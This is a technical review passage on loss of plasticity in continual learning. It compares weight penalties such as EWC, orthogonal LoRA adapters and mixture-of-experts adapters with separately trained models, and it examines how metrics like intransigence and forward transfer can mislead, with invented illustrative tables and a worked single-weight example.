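# Loss of plasticity in continual learning: regularisation and parameter sharing compared with learning each task from scratch

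## Forgetting, plasticity and the methods that protect old tasks

Continual learning means training one system on a sequence of tasks, usually without free access to the data from earlier tasks. Examples include updating a language model with new facts and codebases after its release, and adding categories to an image classifier. By default, a neural network loses accuracy on old tasks as it trains on a new one. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when the loss is nearly total. *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, an article on biological and artificial memory, traces the problem to the way networks store what they learn. Each piece of knowledge depends on many weights (the network's adjustable numbers), and learning something new changes some of those same weights.

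Many remedies for forgetting restrict how far, or in which directions, later training can move the weights. Because learning a new task also requires moving the weights, these restrictions may reduce plasticity, the ability of an already trained model to learn new tasks.

*From Weights to Features* (Ning, Xue and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods that protect old tasks into three families. Replay methods store or regenerate old data and mix them into later training. Regularisation methods penalise harmful changes to the model. Architectural methods give tasks their own parameters or their own update directions. Replay needs old data, which may be unavailable because of privacy rules or storage limits, so much recent work on large models relies on penalties and added parameters.

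### A sequence of three tasks

In the usual set-up, a model trains on T tasks in a fixed order, each with its own training data, and researchers test it on all tasks seen so far. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, used a strict version on text-classification datasets such as news articles and Yelp reviews. The model never trains on old data again, and test inputs carry no label showing which task they come from.

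Testing is easier for a model that is told which task each example comes from. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with handwritten digits split into five tasks, starting with 0 and 1 and ending with 8 and 9. If the model is told that an image comes from the last task, it only has to tell an 8 from a 9. If it isn't told the task, it has to choose among all ten digits, including pairs that never appeared together in training. These two settings are now called task-incremental and class-incremental learning, respectively.

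Here, a(t,i) is the accuracy on task i after training through task t. The immediate accuracy, a(i,i), is measured just after training on task i. For comparison, s(i) is the accuracy of a separate model trained on task i alone, from the same starting point and with the same budget. The numbers below are invented examples for two learners that face the same three tasks.

| Accuracy in percent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
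|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected learner, after task 1 | 90 | – | – |
| Unprotected learner, after task 2 | 62 | 88 | – |
| Unprotected learner, after task 3 | 41 | 65 | 89 |
| Protected learner, after task 1 | 90 | – | – |
| Protected learner, after task 2 | 88 | 80 | – |
| Protected learner, after task 3 | 87 | 79 | 71 |
| Separate model for each task | 90 | 88 | 89 |

Forgetting appears as a drop in scores down a column. On task 1, the unprotected learner falls from 90 to 41, while the protected learner falls only from 90 to 87. Failure to learn appears as a low score on the diagonal, which shows performance on each task immediately after training on it. On task 3, the unprotected learner reaches 89, as good as a separate model. The protected learner reaches only 71, and this 18-point gap reflects a failure to learn the task rather than forgetting.

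At the end, the protected learner averages 79, which is better than the unprotected learner's 65 but worse than the separate models' 89. Across the three tasks, it trails the separate models by 30 points in total. Forgetting accounts for 4 of those points and poor initial learning for 26, so a study that reports only forgetting would miss most of the shortfall.

Forgetting in a real model can be as bad as in the invented case, or worse. Wang and colleagues trained all the weights of T5-large, a language model, on five tasks in sequence. Its average accuracy at the end was 28.5 percent, compared with 80.0 percent when it was trained on all five tasks at once.

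Some of a drop like this may come from the output head, the last layer of the network, which turns internal features into an answer, rather than from lost knowledge. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) froze the rest of each sequentially trained model and retrained only the head. This closed 96 to 99 percent of the accuracy gap to joint training for methods based on replay or on imitating an earlier copy of the model, and about three quarters of it for plain sequential training. Because the head could be retrained before each test, these figures show how much accuracy was recoverable, and a deployed model would score lower.

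### Penalties on changing weights

A weight penalty is an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and it discourages changes to weights that earlier tasks rely on. The standard example is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Suppose a network has learned task A and ended with weights θ^A. During training on task B, EWC minimises

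L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ^A_i)²

L_B is the ordinary loss on task B, the sum runs over all the weights, and λ sets how much the old task counts against the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that anchors each weight to its old value. F_i is the stiffness of the spring for weight i, and it comes from the diagonal of a matrix called the Fisher information:

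F_i = average over the data of (∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θ_i)²

To compute F_i, one measures how strongly the log-probability of the correct answer y responds to a tiny change in weight i, squares the result and averages it over the examples of task A. A large F_i means that the model's answers on task A are sensitive to weight i. With λ = 1, moving a weight by half a unit adds 1.25 to the loss if F_i = 10 but only 0.0125 if F_i = 0.1, so training on task B will mostly change the weights that have little effect on task A.

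The formula comes from Bayesian inference. The posterior distribution over the weights θ after task A becomes the prior for task B. This distribution can't be computed exactly for a large network, so EWC approximates it with a Gaussian centred on θ^A. The Gaussian treats the weights as independent, and is narrow for weights with high F_i and wide for the others.

These shortcuts have drawn criticism. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021), a review, notes that the original derivation covers only two tasks and that its extension to more is open to question. Kirkpatrick and colleagues handle a third task by adding another quadratic penalty. Chaudhry and colleagues found a more practical weakness. When a network fits task A almost perfectly, its gradients on that task are near zero, so the F_i are too, and task A gets almost no protection.

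Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tried EWC without the Fisher weights, penalising changes to every weight equally, on a sequence of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in its own fixed way. The network forgot much less of task A, but it could not learn task B properly because the equal penalty left little spare capacity. With the Fisher weights, it learned task B well. EWC therefore depends on finding enough weights that old tasks can spare, which seems to be hard in large language models. Ning and colleagues applied EWC to models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. When λ was low enough to leave new learning intact, each task still lost about 10 percent of its score by the end of the sequence. Raising λ enough to nearly stop that loss pushed new learning far below the level of unprotected training.

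### Low-rank adapters and orthogonal updates

EWC dates from a time when continual-learning experiments mostly began with untrained networks. More recent methods tend to start from a large pretrained model, freeze it and train small added modules, a change that Lou, Fu and Yu (2026), in *Scaling Continual Learning to 300+ Tasks with Bi-Level Routing Mixture-of-Experts*, describe for image classification. The most common module is the LoRA adapter, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It leaves a weight matrix W_0 untouched and adds the product of two thin matrices:

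W = W_0 + BA

If W_0 has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers, while the full matrix has 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the product BA is also zero and a model with a new adapter initially behaves exactly like the pretrained model.

Freezing the large model does not by itself prevent forgetting. If one adapter serves every task in turn, later tasks overwrite it, and in the five-task experiment of Wang and colleagues such an adapter ended at 43.7 percent. Their own method, O-LoRA, gives each task a new adapter, freezes the earlier ones and steers the new one into directions that the earlier ones do not use. This is an orthogonality constraint between tasks. Liu, Fang and He (2026), in *CoDe-LoRA*, write it as

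A_i A_t^T = 0 for every earlier task i

The rows of A are the input directions to which an adapter responds. For an input x, the adapter adds B(Ax) to the layer's output, which is zero if x is perpendicular to every row of A. The constraint makes each row of A_t perpendicular to each row of A_i, so the new adapter adds nothing for an input that lies entirely within the old adapter's directions. Real inputs from task i also have components outside those directions, so the constraint reduces interference but does not eliminate it. The method relies on Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that an old adapter's directions are a good substitute for the old task's gradients, which an earlier method had to store in full.

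In practice, training enforces the constraint only approximately, by adding to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared entries of A_i A_t^T. Liu and colleagues measured the share of a new update, by squared size, that still fell within the directions of earlier adapters. It was 5.05 to 5.63 percent without the penalty and 0.47 to 0.64 percent with it.

Papers state the constraint differently. Wang and colleagues write the update as AB and require A_i^T A_t = 0, while *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) requires B_i^T B_t = 0. Both constrain the output-side matrix, so, taken literally, they separate the directions in which adapters change a layer's output. The form in Liu and colleagues instead separates the inputs to which adapters respond.

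O-LoRA uses all its adapters together, so there is no need to choose one at test time. Adding them to the pretrained weights gives a single model of the original size.

### Mixture-of-experts adapters

The alternative is to keep several adapters separate and choose among them for each input. *A Comprehensive Survey of Mixture-of-Experts* (Mu and Lin, 2025) describes the common design of a mixture of experts, in which a small component called the router gives every expert a score. The k experts with the highest scores stay active, a softmax turns their scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the active experts' outputs. In a mixture-of-experts adapter, the experts are small modules, often LoRA adapters, attached to a frozen model.

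Yu, Zhuge and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models via Mixture-of-Experts Adapters*, built such a system on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. All tasks share one pool of experts, and each task adds its own router. After each task, the method freezes the experts that the task's router used most. Later tasks can use the frozen experts but can train only the others. If a later task's router selects only frozen experts, the router is the only part that learns.

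Designs differ in whether tasks share experts or have their own. An expert reserved for one task trains on that task and then stays fixed, so later tasks cannot damage it. *Beyond Routing Saturation* (2026) gives every task its own frozen LoRA expert. The remaining errors come mainly from sending inputs to the wrong expert, and storage grows with every task. An expert shared by all tasks can transfer knowledge from one to the next and adds no storage, but the tasks compete for the same weights. *Beyond CLIP Generalization* (2025) uses a fixed number of shared experts for the whole sequence, and only the number of routers grows.

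Many systems combine the two. *CL-Anomaly* (2026), an anomaly-detection method, has a private adapter for each task alongside a shared pool. The system by Lou and colleagues adds one shared, always-active expert to its reserved experts. After the first task, this shared expert changes very slowly, keeping 99.9 percent of its old weights at each update. *DIMoE-Adapters* (2026) freezes old experts but lets a new task's router select them alongside new ones, so they can be reused without being overwritten. A model can learn a new task about as freely with a dedicated expert as with a separate adapter, but protecting old tasks may limit learning when the new task has to use shared or frozen experts.

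### Two meanings of "loss of plasticity"

In the invented table, the protected learner did poorly on task 3 because its weights were held in place. Chaudhry and colleagues call a model's inability to learn new tasks "intransigence". They expect a trade-off in which heavier regularisation reduces forgetting but increases intransigence.

Networks can also lose the ability to learn when nothing protects old tasks. This second phenomenon, loss of trainability, comes from long training itself. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on 2,000 tasks in a row, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of object apart. They used ordinary methods that did not tie the weights to old solutions, and they did not test whether the network remembered old tasks. Accuracy on the current task still fell, from 89 percent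 on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) found the same kind of decline in language models of 5 million to 314 million parameters, though it began later in the larger ones.

The literature often uses "loss of plasticity" for both. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) treats plasticity and trainability as synonyms, and *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) notes that authors often mix the terms. This confusion has affected how researchers interpret results. Dohare and colleagues revisited experiments by Chaudhry and colleagues that others might take as early evidence of fading trainability. They noted that the effect nearly disappeared once the output heads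 of old tasks were removed, which means that interference from old tasks had caused most of it.

Removing the protection and training on the next task can, in principle, show whether the protection or a loss of plasticity is impairing learning. If the model then learns as well as a fresh one, the protection was the cause. If it still learns poorly, long training has damaged the weights. The two problems need different remedies. Dohare and colleagues found that pulling all weights mildly towards zero considerably reduced the loss of trainability. In the experiment of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, however, pulling all weights towards an old solution with equal strength blocked new learning.

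### Two meanings of "from scratch"

The comparison with separate models has a similar ambiguity. In the older sense, "training from scratch" means starting from random weights. *TFGN* (2026), a study of continual pretraining, uses the phrase this way and contrasts it with starting from a pretrained model. Retraining from random weights is common in industry when data change. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) reports that continuing to train an old network was slower and less accurate than starting over, until the experimenters shrank the old weights and mixed in some random ones.

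In work on pretrained models, learning a task from scratch usually means training a fresh adapter on an unchanged pretrained model. The adapter has not been trained on earlier tasks in the sequence, but it still benefits from pretraining. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) found that pretraining in effect multiplies the amount of data available for the new task. Results from Yu and colleagues give an idea of the size of the advantage. Across eleven image datasets, unchanged CLIP averaged 65.3 percent accuracy, while training a separate adapter for each dataset averaged 88.3 percent and fully retraining CLIP for each dataset averaged 89.2 percent.

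This makes the fresh adapter a much stronger competitor than a random network. A continual learner can outperform a random network simply because earlier tasks have taught it generally useful features, such as edges and shapes in images. A fresh adapter gets such features from pretraining, so earlier tasks help only where they supply something that pretraining lacks. The fresh adapter is also not constrained by old tasks and has not lost plasticity through long training. It takes little storage too. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred adapted versions of the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3 take up about 354 gigabytes with adapters and about 35 terabytes as full copies.

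Separate adapters do not forget, since nothing overwrites them. However, storage grows with the number of tasks, the system must pick the right adapter for each input, and related tasks cannot help one another. A method that protects old tasks inside shared parameters can avoid some of these drawbacks, but it may also prevent some new learning. Whether it is worth using depends on how much new learning it prevents and how much the avoided drawbacks matter.

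## Measuring the ability to learn against a separately trained model

Researchers measure how much new learning a protective method prevents by comparing its accuracy on a new task with another model's accuracy. They disagree about which other model to use, and they often give different quantities the same name.

### Immediate accuracy and its references

The simplest measure is the mean immediate accuracy over the T tasks:

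LA = (1/T) Σ_i a(i,i)

*A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) calls this "learning accuracy". Measuring it requires no second model, but a low value can mean either poor learning or a hard task. An immediate accuracy of 71 percent is bad if a fresh model reaches 89 percent, but good if a fresh model reaches 65 percent. Learning accuracy also hardly varies on easy benchmarks, and *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues, 2026) found it roughly equal across very different methods.

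Intransigence adds a reference. Chaudhry and colleagues define it for task k as

I_k = a*_k − a(k,k)

where a*_k is the accuracy on task k of a model trained on the data of tasks 1 to k together. Lower is better, and a negative value means that learning the tasks in sequence helped. This reference model has the old data, which the continual learner usually lacks, so the score mixes the cost of protecting old tasks with the cost of not having their data. If the tasks are related, the old data raise a*_k, and a learner that does as well as a fresh model still looks intransigent. If the tasks compete for space in a small network, a*_k falls and poor learning looks acceptable. Chaudhry and colleagues allow for other references, for instance when this one is too expensive to train.

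Servia-Rodriguez, Mascolo and Kwon (2021), in *Knowing when we do not know*, considered access to all the data too strong an assumption for incremental learning. They kept the formula but trained each reference model on one task in isolation:

I_k = s(k) − a(k,k)

This version of the comparison is directly relevant to choosing between one continual learner and a set of separate models. It doesn't show what causes a gap in performance, which may come from the protection of earlier tasks, damage from long training, or a poor starting point left by the previous task.

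Work on adapters often reports the same quantity with the sign reversed and calls it forward transfer. Dragomir, Pintilie and colleagues (2026), in *JumpLoRA*, define it as

FWT = (1/T) Σ_i [a(i,i) − s(i)]

A model can score low on this measure even without protection for earlier tasks. In one experiment, the language model T5 was trained on four text-classification datasets in sequence. An unprotected baseline, which learned a new LoRA adapter for each task in turn, scored −17.1 points, the furthest behind the separately trained models. ELLA, which penalises changes to weights that earlier tasks altered strongly, scored −1.5. The baseline probably did worst because earlier updates had left it with a worse starting point.

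A third possible reference is the unprotected sequential learner. *NIRANTAR* (2025), a speech-recognition benchmark, measures forward transfer against an incrementally fine-tuned model and intransigence against a jointly trained one. Comparing with an unprotected learner isolates the effect of the protection, but a poor learner is easy to beat. Against this reference, ELLA would score about +15.6 in the experiment of Dragomir and colleagues, although separate training still outperformed it.

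Theoretical work tends to use losses instead of accuracies. Qiao and Mahdavi (2025), in *Merge before Forget*, define the intransigence of a sequence of LoRA updates as

I_t = Σ_{i≤t} [L_i(W_0 + B_i A_i) − L_i(W_0 + B*_i A*_i)]

where L_i is the loss on test data for task i and the starred matrices are the optimal adapter for that task. This form is convenient for proofs, but an optimal adapter is an ideal that no training run is sure to reach. The score is also a sum, so it tends to grow with the number of tasks.

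### Accuracy before training and after a few examples

"Forward transfer" has another common meaning, the accuracy on a task before the model has trained on it. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) gives the formula

FWT = (1/(T−1)) Σ_{j≥2} [a(j−1,j) − b_j]

where b_j is the accuracy of an untrained or reference model. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) defines this kind of forward transfer and the comparison with a single-task model side by side, which at least makes the difference visible.

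Accuracy before training shows whether earlier tasks already help with a later one, but not how well the model will learn once training starts. *Towards Robust and Efficient Continual Language Learning* (Fisch, Rannen-Triki and colleagues, 2023) found models that started a new task with better performance than a freshly initialised one but then improved more slowly. Inamdar and colleagues add that the measure is zero for every method when the new task has class labels the model has never produced.

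Their alternative is to give the model a few examples of a task it has not yet learned and then test it. Let a_k(t,j) be the accuracy on task j when a model trained through task t adapts to k examples of task j. The average over unseen tasks is

(1/(T−t)) Σ_{j>t} a_k(t,j)

With ten examples, this measure distinguished methods that had similar immediate accuracy. It captures how quickly a model can begin to learn, but a model that starts slowly may still catch up after thousands of examples. A comparison with learning from scratch would also require training a fresh model on the same few examples.

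An older measure, the learning curve area, averages the accuracy Z_k over every number of examples from 0 to K:

LCA_K = (1/(K+1)) Σ_{k=0..K} Z_k

Inamdar and colleagues object that this measures average performance, not the rate of improvement. A model that stays at 60 percent throughout gets the same score as one that climbs evenly from 40 to 80.

### Measures that include speed

In reinforcement learning, where training data are expensive to collect, researchers often care about the whole learning curve. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, built a benchmark of 20 simulated robot-arm tasks, with a million training steps for each. If p_i(t) is the success rate on task i at step t, the average height of the learning curve is

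AUC_i = (1/Δ) ∫ p_i(t) dt

where the integral covers the Δ steps of training on task i. They compare it with AUC_i^b, the same quantity for a network trained on task i alone:

FT_i = (AUC_i − AUC_i^b) / (1 − AUC_i^b)

A continual learner can have a positive FT and still perform worse than the separate network at the end of training. Suppose the separate network fails for the first half of training and then succeeds 80 percent of the time, so its average success rate is 0.4. A continual learner that fails for only the first quarter and then succeeds 80 percent of the time averages 0.6, so its FT is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. Another learner that succeeds 60 percent of the time throughout training has the same average and FT, but its final success rate is 20 percentage points below the separate network's.

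The denominator also gives easy tasks more weight. If the continual learner's curve is on average 0.1 below the reference, FT is −0.17 when the reference is 0.4 and −1.0 when the reference is 0.9. Wołczyk and colleagues left out trivial tasks because the formula is undefined when the reference is 1. They also acknowledge that the score depends on the learning algorithm's hyperparameters.

A score of zero means different things for related and unrelated tasks. *ARROW* (2026), which uses a similar normalised difference from single-task runs, treats zero as optimal plasticity when tasks are unrelated, since earlier tasks cannot help with later ones. When tasks are related, a method that scores zero may have failed to benefit from earlier tasks. Wołczyk and colleagues estimated the available transfer by training networks on pairs of tasks and taking the most helpful predecessor for each task.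 The average for their 20-task sequence was 0.46, so a method that scored zero would match separate training but miss most of the available benefit.

Fisch and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. They recorded the lowest loss reached within B updates, Perf(B), and took the area under that curve on a logarithmic scale:

PerfAUC = ∫ Perf(e^b) db, for b from 0 to log 10,000

Their score is the share of the independently fine-tuned model's area that the continual method removes:

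(PerfAUC_ind − PerfAUC_m) / (PerfAUC_ind − L)

Here, m is the method, ind is independent fine-tuning from the original pretrained weights, and L is the lowest possible area. On a logarithmic scale, the first 100 updates count as much as the next 9,900, so the score depends mostly on how fast the method learns at the start. Perf uses the best loss so far, so later deterioration does not affect it.

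Using this score, Fisch and colleagues showed that the previous task can strongly affect how well a model learns the next one, even when nothing protects what the model learned before. T5 scored above +5 percent on 73 percent of the next tasks they tried after first training on a sentence-similarity dataset, and below −5 percent on 70 percent of them after first training on a mathematics dataset. They had searched for pairs of tasks with strong effects, so these shares overstate how common such effects are.

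Some measures use learning speed rather than final performance. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) divides the number of epochs a model needs to reach 90 percent accuracy on a first task by the number it needs on a second. If the two tasks are equally hard, a ratio above 1 means that the model learned the second task faster. The ratio is undefined for a model that never reaches 90 percent, which is when protection does the most harm.

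### How the reference can reverse a ranking

When two methods share a reference, the choice of reference can't change which has the lower mean intransigence, because it adds the same amount to both scores. But researchers often build the reference from the same architecture as the method under test. Methods with different architectures then have different references, which can change their ranking.

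In the following invented example, method A uses a small adapter and method B a large one. The small adapter does well on one task but has too little capacity for several tasks trained together. The large one overfits slightly on a single task and benefits from the extra data in joint training.

| Accuracy in percent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, just before training on the task | – | 40 | 44 | 42 |
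| Method A, just after | 90 | 82 | 80 | 84 |
| Small adapter trained on the task alone | 90 | 88 | 89 | 89 |
| Small adapter trained on all tasks so far | 90 | 86 | 85 | 87 |
| Method B, just before training on the task | – | 55 | 61 | 58 |
| Method B, just after | 90 | 84 | 84 | 86 |
| Large adapter trained on the task alone | 90 | 87 | 87 | 88 |
| Large adapter trained on all tasks so far | 90 | 92 | 94 | 92 |

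These accuracies give the following scores, with 35 percent as the accuracy of an untrained model.

| Measure | Method A | Method B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean immediate accuracy | 84 | 86 | B |
| Intransigence against separate training | 5 | 2 | B |
| Intransigence against training on all tasks so far | 3 | 6 | A |
| Accuracy before training, minus 35 | 7 | 23 | B |
| Gain from training on the task, a(i,i) − a(i−1,i) | 39 | 26 | A |

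Method B learns each new task nearly as well as a separate adapter of the same size. It looks worse against joint training only because joint training works so well with its larger adapter. The last row shows a measure that Kim and colleagues use, which lowers method B's score for what it could already do before training.

For someone deciding whether to use continual learning at all, the most useful reference for both methods is the best separate adapter they have the resources to use. Here that is the small adapter, whose accuracy of 89 percent is 5 points above method A and 3 points above method B. A reference that matches each method's architecture is better for estimating how much the sequential training itself reduces accuracy.

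### What a fair baseline holds fixed

The separate model should start from the same weights as the continual learner did before its first task. Otherwise, the comparison partly measures the value of pretraining. Fisch and colleagues kept the architecture, batch size and learning rate the same in every run and varied only the initial weights, so any difference in their score came from those weights.

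Both learners should also have the same number of trainable parameters, counted either per task or in total. In the audio experiments of Servia-Rodriguez and colleagues, the continual model took up 5.1 megabytes and each single-task model 4.9 to 5.0, so the comparison was even per task, but the four separate models together needed about four times the storage. Matching the total would mean shrinking each separate network to about a quarter of its size, which makes sense on a phone with little memory but less so for small adapters on a server.

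Short training favours the learner that starts closer to a solution. Dragomir and colleagues trained for a single pass over each dataset, and Wołczyk and colleagues for a million steps on each task. If the separate model is still improving when training stops, a continual learner with a head start may beat it but lose that lead with longer training. A learning curve for the separate model would show whether it was still improving.

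Tuning can bias the comparison in either direction. Wołczyk and colleagues chose hyperparameters for the best average performance across tasks, so their forward-transfer scores don't show how well each method could learn new tasks if it were tuned only for that. Servia-Rodriguez and colleagues minimised (1 − A_k) + F_k + I_k, the sum of average error, forgetting and intransigence. Average error already includes the other two, so this sum counts them twice. Dragomir and colleagues set ELLA's penalty strength separately for each task order, which would be possible in deployment only if the upcoming tasks were known in advance. A fair comparison would give the separate models a similar number of tuning runs and choose the penalty without looking at later tasks.

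Finally, the continual learner and the separate models need the same information at test time. Without task labels, a continual learner has to choose among the classes of all tasks so far, as in the earlier digit example, and part of its intransigence then comes from confusing tasks. Chaudhry and colleagues found that keeping a few old examples reduced intransigence considerably, because the model could compare old classes with new ones. Giving both systems the task label for each input removes this confusion. Alternatively, the separate models can be combined with a router that selects one of them for each input, so that routing errors are included in their score.

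Measuring small gaps also requires repeated runs. Wołczyk and colleagues typically used 20 random seeds and reported confidence intervals. Dragomir and colleagues used three seeds, which is few for judging whether their sparse version of ELLA (−0.8) really learned new tasks better than the original (−1.5).

### Why the final average hides poor learning

Most studies report A_T, the average accuracy on all tasks at the end of the sequence. It splits exactly into three parts:

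A_T = (1/T) Σ s(i) − (1/T) Σ [s(i) − a(i,i)] − (1/T) Σ [a(i,i) − a(T,i)]

The first part is the average of the separate models, the second is what the learner failed to learn, and the third is what it forgot. For the protected learner in the earlier three-task table, this gives 89 − 8.7 − 1.3 = 79. A learner that matched every separate model and then forgot 10 points per task would also score 79, but it would need stronger protection, whereas the learner in the table would need looser protection.

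The average also gives little weight to recent learning. After ten tasks, if a learner that should reach 90 percent on the tenth scores zero, its average falls by only 9 points. Kim and colleagues make the same criticism, and note that the average of A_t over all stages of training usually follows the same trend.

Adding a forgetting score helps, but the score depends on how forgetting is defined. Chaudhry and colleagues measure it from the highest accuracy the model ever reached on a task, rather than from its accuracy immediately after learning that task. If accuracy on task 1 goes from 70 to 80, 60 and finally 50 percent as the model learns later tasks, their definition gives 30 points of forgetting and the other gives 20. Their score captures the temporary improvement from a later task, but it no longer fits the three-part sum. A reader can calculate either score from the full table of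 a(t,i) and the values of s(i).

### Separating the output head from the rest of the model

Every accuracy also depends on the output head, so Kim and colleagues measured the same models in several ways. The trained head gives the usual accuracy. A probe, a new linear classifier trained on the model's frozen features, shows how much information a fresh head could recover. To assess the backbone, or everything below the head, they clustered the features and checked how well the clusters matched the true classes. They also classified each example by the nearest class average.

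They then looked for a trade-off between two scores:

BWT = (1/(T−1)) Σ_{i<T} [a(T,i) − a(i,i)]

FWT = (1/(T−1)) Σ_{i≥2} [a(i,i) − a(i−1,i)]

Backward transfer (BWT) is negative when the model forgets. Forward transfer (FWT) here is the gain from training on a task, so it doesn't involve a separately trained model. A negative correlation between the two would mean that models that gain more from new tasks also forget more.

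One part of the study covered six runs of the language model Llama-3.2-1B, three with LoRA adapters and three with prompt tuning, which trains a few added input vectors. The correlation at the trained head was −0.998, which looks like an almost perfect trade-off. In the backbone, it was −0.580 when measured by clustering and −0.563 when measured by nearest class average.

The figure of −0.998 mostly reflects how FWT and BWT are calculated. The head scores near zero on a task before training on its labels, and falls back towards zero after training on later tasks. FWT is therefore close to the average immediate accuracy, and BWT is close to the negative of that number. With LoRA on a dataset of banking queries, for example, FWT was 87.5 and BWT was −86.1. With prompt tuning, which barely learned the task, they were 17.7 and −18.6. The backbone figures are also weak evidence, because with only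 six runs a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

The main study's results suggest the opposite. Across ten language models, the correlation at the head averaged only −0.13. It was positive in all four encoder models, which classify text, and negative in all six generative ones. In the backbone it averaged −0.74 and was negative in all 150 combinations of model, clustering algorithm and score. These combinations reuse the same trained models, so they provide much less evidence than 150 independent tests would. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a(i,i) appears in both formulas with opposite signs, which pushes the correlation towards negative values. They base their argument on the relation being much stronger and more consistent in the backbone than at the head.

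Kim and colleagues' comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning is less consistent. Measured by clustering on the banking queries, LoRA lost less old structure (1.9 points against 3.7) and gained less from new tasks (2.7 against 6.1), and they conclude that LoRA improves stability but reduces plasticity. Measured by nearest class average on the same dataset, though, LoRA lost more (3.9 against 2.3) and gained nearly as much (6.3 against 6.7). On another dataset of user requests, LoRA lost more and gained slightly more even when measured by clustering.

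The head can reach high accuracy even if the backbone has stopped learning. When Kim and colleagues retrained only the head before each measurement, one method's FWT on a relation-extraction dataset fell from 94.4 to 4.9. Nearly all of the apparent learning had come from attaching new labels to features the model already had. They also tested KLDA, which fits a simple classifier to the features of a fixed backbone. It reached 92.8 to 97.4 percent on every dataset, close to the 96.4 percent average of joint training. Because a method can do very well on such benchmarks with no plasticity in the backbone, they are poorly suited to measuring how much protection against forgetting reduces plasticity.

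The shared term also affects the standard measures of forgetting and intransigence. Suppose two learners both end at 20 percent accuracy on an old task for which a separate model reaches 90 percent. The first learner had initially reached 90 percent, so it has 70 points of forgetting and no intransigence. The second had reached only 60 percent, so it has 40 points of forgetting and 30 of intransigence. The second learner's poorer learning preserved nothing, since both ended at the same accuracy, but a chart of the two measures would appear to show a trade-off.

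A cleaner test varies how strongly one method protects earlier learning, and measures forgetting and new learning on different tasks. Servia-Rodriguez and colleagues did this with a small network that learned to identify people from motion data and then to recognise their activities. As they raised the weight of a penalty for departing from the old solution from 0.001 to 1, forgetting of the first task fell from 0.218 to 0.007, while intransigence on the second task, measured against a separately trained network, rose from −0.007 to 0.042. The two scores use no accuracy measurement in common, so the trade-off isn't built into the formulas. It was small, however, as the rise in intransigence amounts to about 13 of roughly 270 validation examples.

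## Mathematical analysis: what protection removes from the next task

In a model small enough to solve on paper, one can change the protection alone and calculate exactly what the next task loses.

### A penalty on one weight

Suppose a network has a single weight, θ. The loss on the old task is ½θ², which is lowest at 0, and the loss on the new task is ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at 1. The two curves are equally steep, so the stiffness F in the EWC formula is 1. After the old task, θ sits at 0, and training on the new task minimises

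½(θ − 1)² + (λ/2)θ²

The derivative is (θ − 1) + λθ, and setting it to zero gives

θ = 1/(1 + λ)

| Penalty strength | θ | Old-task loss | New-task loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 1 | 0 .500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| λ = 3 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.281 | 0.312 |
| Two separate weights | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising λ from 1 to 3 lowers the loss on the old task by 0.094 and raises the loss on the new one by 0.156. Setting λ = 1 gives the same answer as training on both tasks together, and no value of λ brings the sum of the two losses below 0.25. Two separate models avoid this remaining loss because they don't share the weight.

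Now suppose that k old tasks all have their optimum at 0 and each leaves its own penalty behind, as in the version of EWC that Kirkpatrick and colleagues used for a third task. The solution becomes

θ = 1/(1 + kλ)

With λ = 1, the parameters move half of the way to the new task's optimum after one old task, a fifth of the way after four and a tenth after nine. If the penalties have different anchors, the solution is a weighted average of the anchors and the new optimum, and the new optimum still has a weight of 1/(1 + kλ).

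After nine old tasks, the new-task loss is 0.405, only 19 percent below its initial value of 0.5. No other value of the single weight would give a lower average loss over the ten tasks, because the loss is lowest at 0 for the nine old tasks and at 1 for the new one. That average is 0.045, which looks very good even though the model has barely learned the newest task.

Protection hurts the new task only when both tasks depend on the same weight. If the old task's loss has curvature f in that weight and the new task's has curvature h, the solution is θ = h/(h + λf). When f is zero, θ reaches 1 and protection doesn't affect the new task. A large network may have enough spare weights for early tasks, but each new penalty tends to leave fewer.

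The calculation assumes that losses are quadratic and that training reaches the minimum. Real losses are only roughly quadratic, and only near the old solution. The calculation's main prediction is still easy to test. With a fixed λ and accumulating penalties, the gap s(i) − a(i,i) should widen along the sequence, even if forgetting stays low.

### A trade-off between tasks that agree

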